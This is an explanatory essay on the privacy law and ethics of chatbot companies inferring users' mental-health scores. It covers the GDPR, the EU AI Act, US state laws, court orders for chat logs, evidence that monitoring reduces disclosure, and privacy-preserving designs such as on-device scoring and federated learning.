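The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing health data unless a specific exception applies, such as the user's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this restriction also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A depression score is therefore very likely to count as health data, even if the company calculated it from messages about recipes and work.

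The GDPR also regulates profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's health or behaviour. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by software if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Showing a helpline banner probably doesn't have such an effect, but closing an account or sending the police might. The law has an exception for protecting someone's life, but it covers health data only when the person is unable to consent.

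Users can also ask a company for the data it holds about them. Karnam and colleagues obtained their 300 ChatGPT histories by having participants request their own data and donate it. The same right should cover a stored distress score, so a company that scores its users should expect some of them to read their scores.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal only for an organization that could reasonably identify the person. This would make little difference to a chatbot company's own logs, because the company can connect them to accounts.

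The EU's AI Act separately bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. The law firm CMS notes that the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text under the Commission's guidelines. A school that scanned pupils' messages for distress would therefore not break this rule, though the GDPR would still apply.

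The EU's AI Act treats how someone types differently from what they type. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* lists keystrokes as an example of what the ban covers. Likewise, a system that detects sadness in a user's voice uses biometric data, but one that labels a transcript, as Phang and colleagues' software did, doesn't.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act allows biometric emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that EU governments had approved amendments to the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, says the amendments delayed the duties for this class of systems until 2 December 2027. Rules on telling people they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European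 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, the whole Act is expected to apply in 2028.

### What US law restricts

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover what people tell a general-purpose chatbot. Some users still assume these conversations have the same protection as therapy, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite.

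Some states have filled part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers mental health information, including what a company infers from other data. A company must get consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary to provide a service the user asked for. Scoring a user for depression isn't clearly necessary to help them write a cover letter, so it may require consent. Washington residents can sue over violations, but Nevada's similar law doesn't let individuals sue.

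The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead users about privacy. In 2023 it took action against BetterHelp, an online therapy service that had promised to keep users' health data private but shared them with advertisers, and BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. A similar promise to use distress scores only for safety may not be enough, because the scores could also be valuable to advertisers.

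### When courts ask for chat logs

A company may also have to hand over data that it would rather keep private. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers, and was unrelated to anything most of these users had done. It stopped applying to new conversations that September.

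The court later required OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld the decision in January 2026. Letting only the lawyers and experts in a case see the conversations lowers the risk of exposure, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that removing names alone wouldn't stop someone from recognizing a user.

Users' families may want the logs as evidence in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint relies on his conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, which the family used as evidence that the company should have done more. A similar record could hurt the user in a custody dispute, even if the system had wrongly flagged messages about a novel.

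### Do people say less when they know someone is looking?

The best evidence on this question comes from outside chatbot research. In 2011 the psychiatrist Christopher Warner and colleagues compared US soldiers' answers on a routine mental health screening after deployment with their answers on an anonymous survey. Reports of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common on the anonymous survey. Soldiers had an unusually strong reason to hide problems, because admitting them could affect their careers. Chatbot users may hide less from a system that only offers a helpline number.

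In a 2014 experiment, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid to disclose things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was controlling it. This suggests that users may tolerate automatic scanning better than human review.

The evidence from chatbot logs is much harder to interpret. Karnam and colleagues found that participants disclosed more kinds of personal data to ChatGPT over time, and that most were disclosing some by mid-2025. But people may disclose more because they don't think about who could read it. The researchers also warn that people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, may have behaved differently because they knew others would see their chats. WildChat's heavy users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in the donated ChatGPT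 histories. The two groups used different services, so the gap doesn't show that being observed made people say less.

Even a modest drop in disclosure would weaken a detector. Suppose it finds 90% of users in crisis, but one in five users in crisis stop mentioning their thoughts once they learn about the monitoring. If the detector can't identify those who stay silent, its sensitivity falls to 72%. The silent users may also lose the only place where they felt able to talk. A company could measure how monitoring affects disclosure by giving randomly chosen groups different but accurate explanations of it and later asking them, anonymously, what they had held back.

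### Ways to reduce the exposure

The strongest protection for a score is to calculate it on the user's device and show it only to her. The company then has no score to leak, sell or hand to a court. But it usually still has the conversation, because the chatbot runs on its servers. An abusive partner with access to the phone could also see the result. Calculating the score on a phone may also require a smaller model. A 27-billion-parameter model, the size of Ash's, needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter, which is more than most phones can spare.

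If the company calculates the score on its servers and shows it only to the user, the company can use a larger model. This can keep the score from advertisers and most employees, but the company still holds it. In both cases the user has to decide how to respond to the score. Someone who is suicidal may ignore a warning, and nobody else will know that she received one.

*Federated learning* lets a company train a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each phone computes an update to the model from its own data and sends only that update to the company, which combines the updates from many phones. This suits a hybrid model because the company can supply the shared part while the personal adjustment stays on the phone.

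For example, Joan's phone can estimate her usual mood without the company ever receiving her ratings. The company sends her phone the group's average distress score of 6. Her own nine ratings average 8, so the phone gives the two averages equal weight, as before, and estimates 7. The company could learn the group average by collecting noisy totals from many phones.

For larger models, the model changes a phone sends can reveal some of the data used to calculate them. Companies can reduce this risk by combining many users' changes before anyone can inspect them, or by adding noise. Federated learning is therefore a good way to protect mood diaries, but it does less to protect conversations the company already has.

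Deleting data quickly limits what a hacker, a new owner or a court can obtain later. It doesn't protect data that hasn't been deleted yet, and a court order can block the deletion. It also conflicts with personal models, which need long histories, although the change alerts described earlier wouldn't require a company to keep them. Once the company has learned Joan's normal habits, it needs only her average, her daily spread and yesterday's running score. Those three numbers are still a profile of her, but they reveal far less than months of conversations.

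Users who are asked to opt in need to know what they are agreeing to. Wang and colleagues suggest showing users, at the end of a conversation, what a model could infer about them, warning them when details become revealing in combination, and offering a mode that limits such inferences. They didn't test whether these ideas help. If the company stored the end-of-conversation summary, it could create a new sensitive record.

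A company should also ask users for separate consent to train a model on their data and to score them with one. A few thousand volunteers can supply enough data to train a pooled model, which the company could then run on a billion people who never volunteered. Those people could not avoid being scored by refusing to share questionnaire answers.

### Do companies have a duty to look?

Supporters of monitoring can point out that companies already store these conversations and scan them for misuse. If a company can see that someone is planning suicide, privacy seems a weak reason to ignore it. The New York and California laws that require a response to suicidal users already depend on companies doing some monitoring.

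A partial precedent is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means disclosing confidential information. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a chatbot company may have only a flag that is wrong seven times out of eight. A duty that began only once a company had detected a problem would also give companies a reason not to look for problems.

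The case for checking a user's conversations is strongest when they describe an immediate danger. Software can check the current conversation, offer help if needed, and discard the result if nothing is wrong, so it doesn't need a lasting record of the user's mental health. Some serious cases will still need human review and a record of what the company did.

The case for scoring everyone's long-term mental health is much weaker. The pooled model tested on ordinary ChatGPT histories was too inaccurate for screening, so using it would mean making sensitive inferences about every user for little benefit. A questionnaire at least lets users decide whether to answer.
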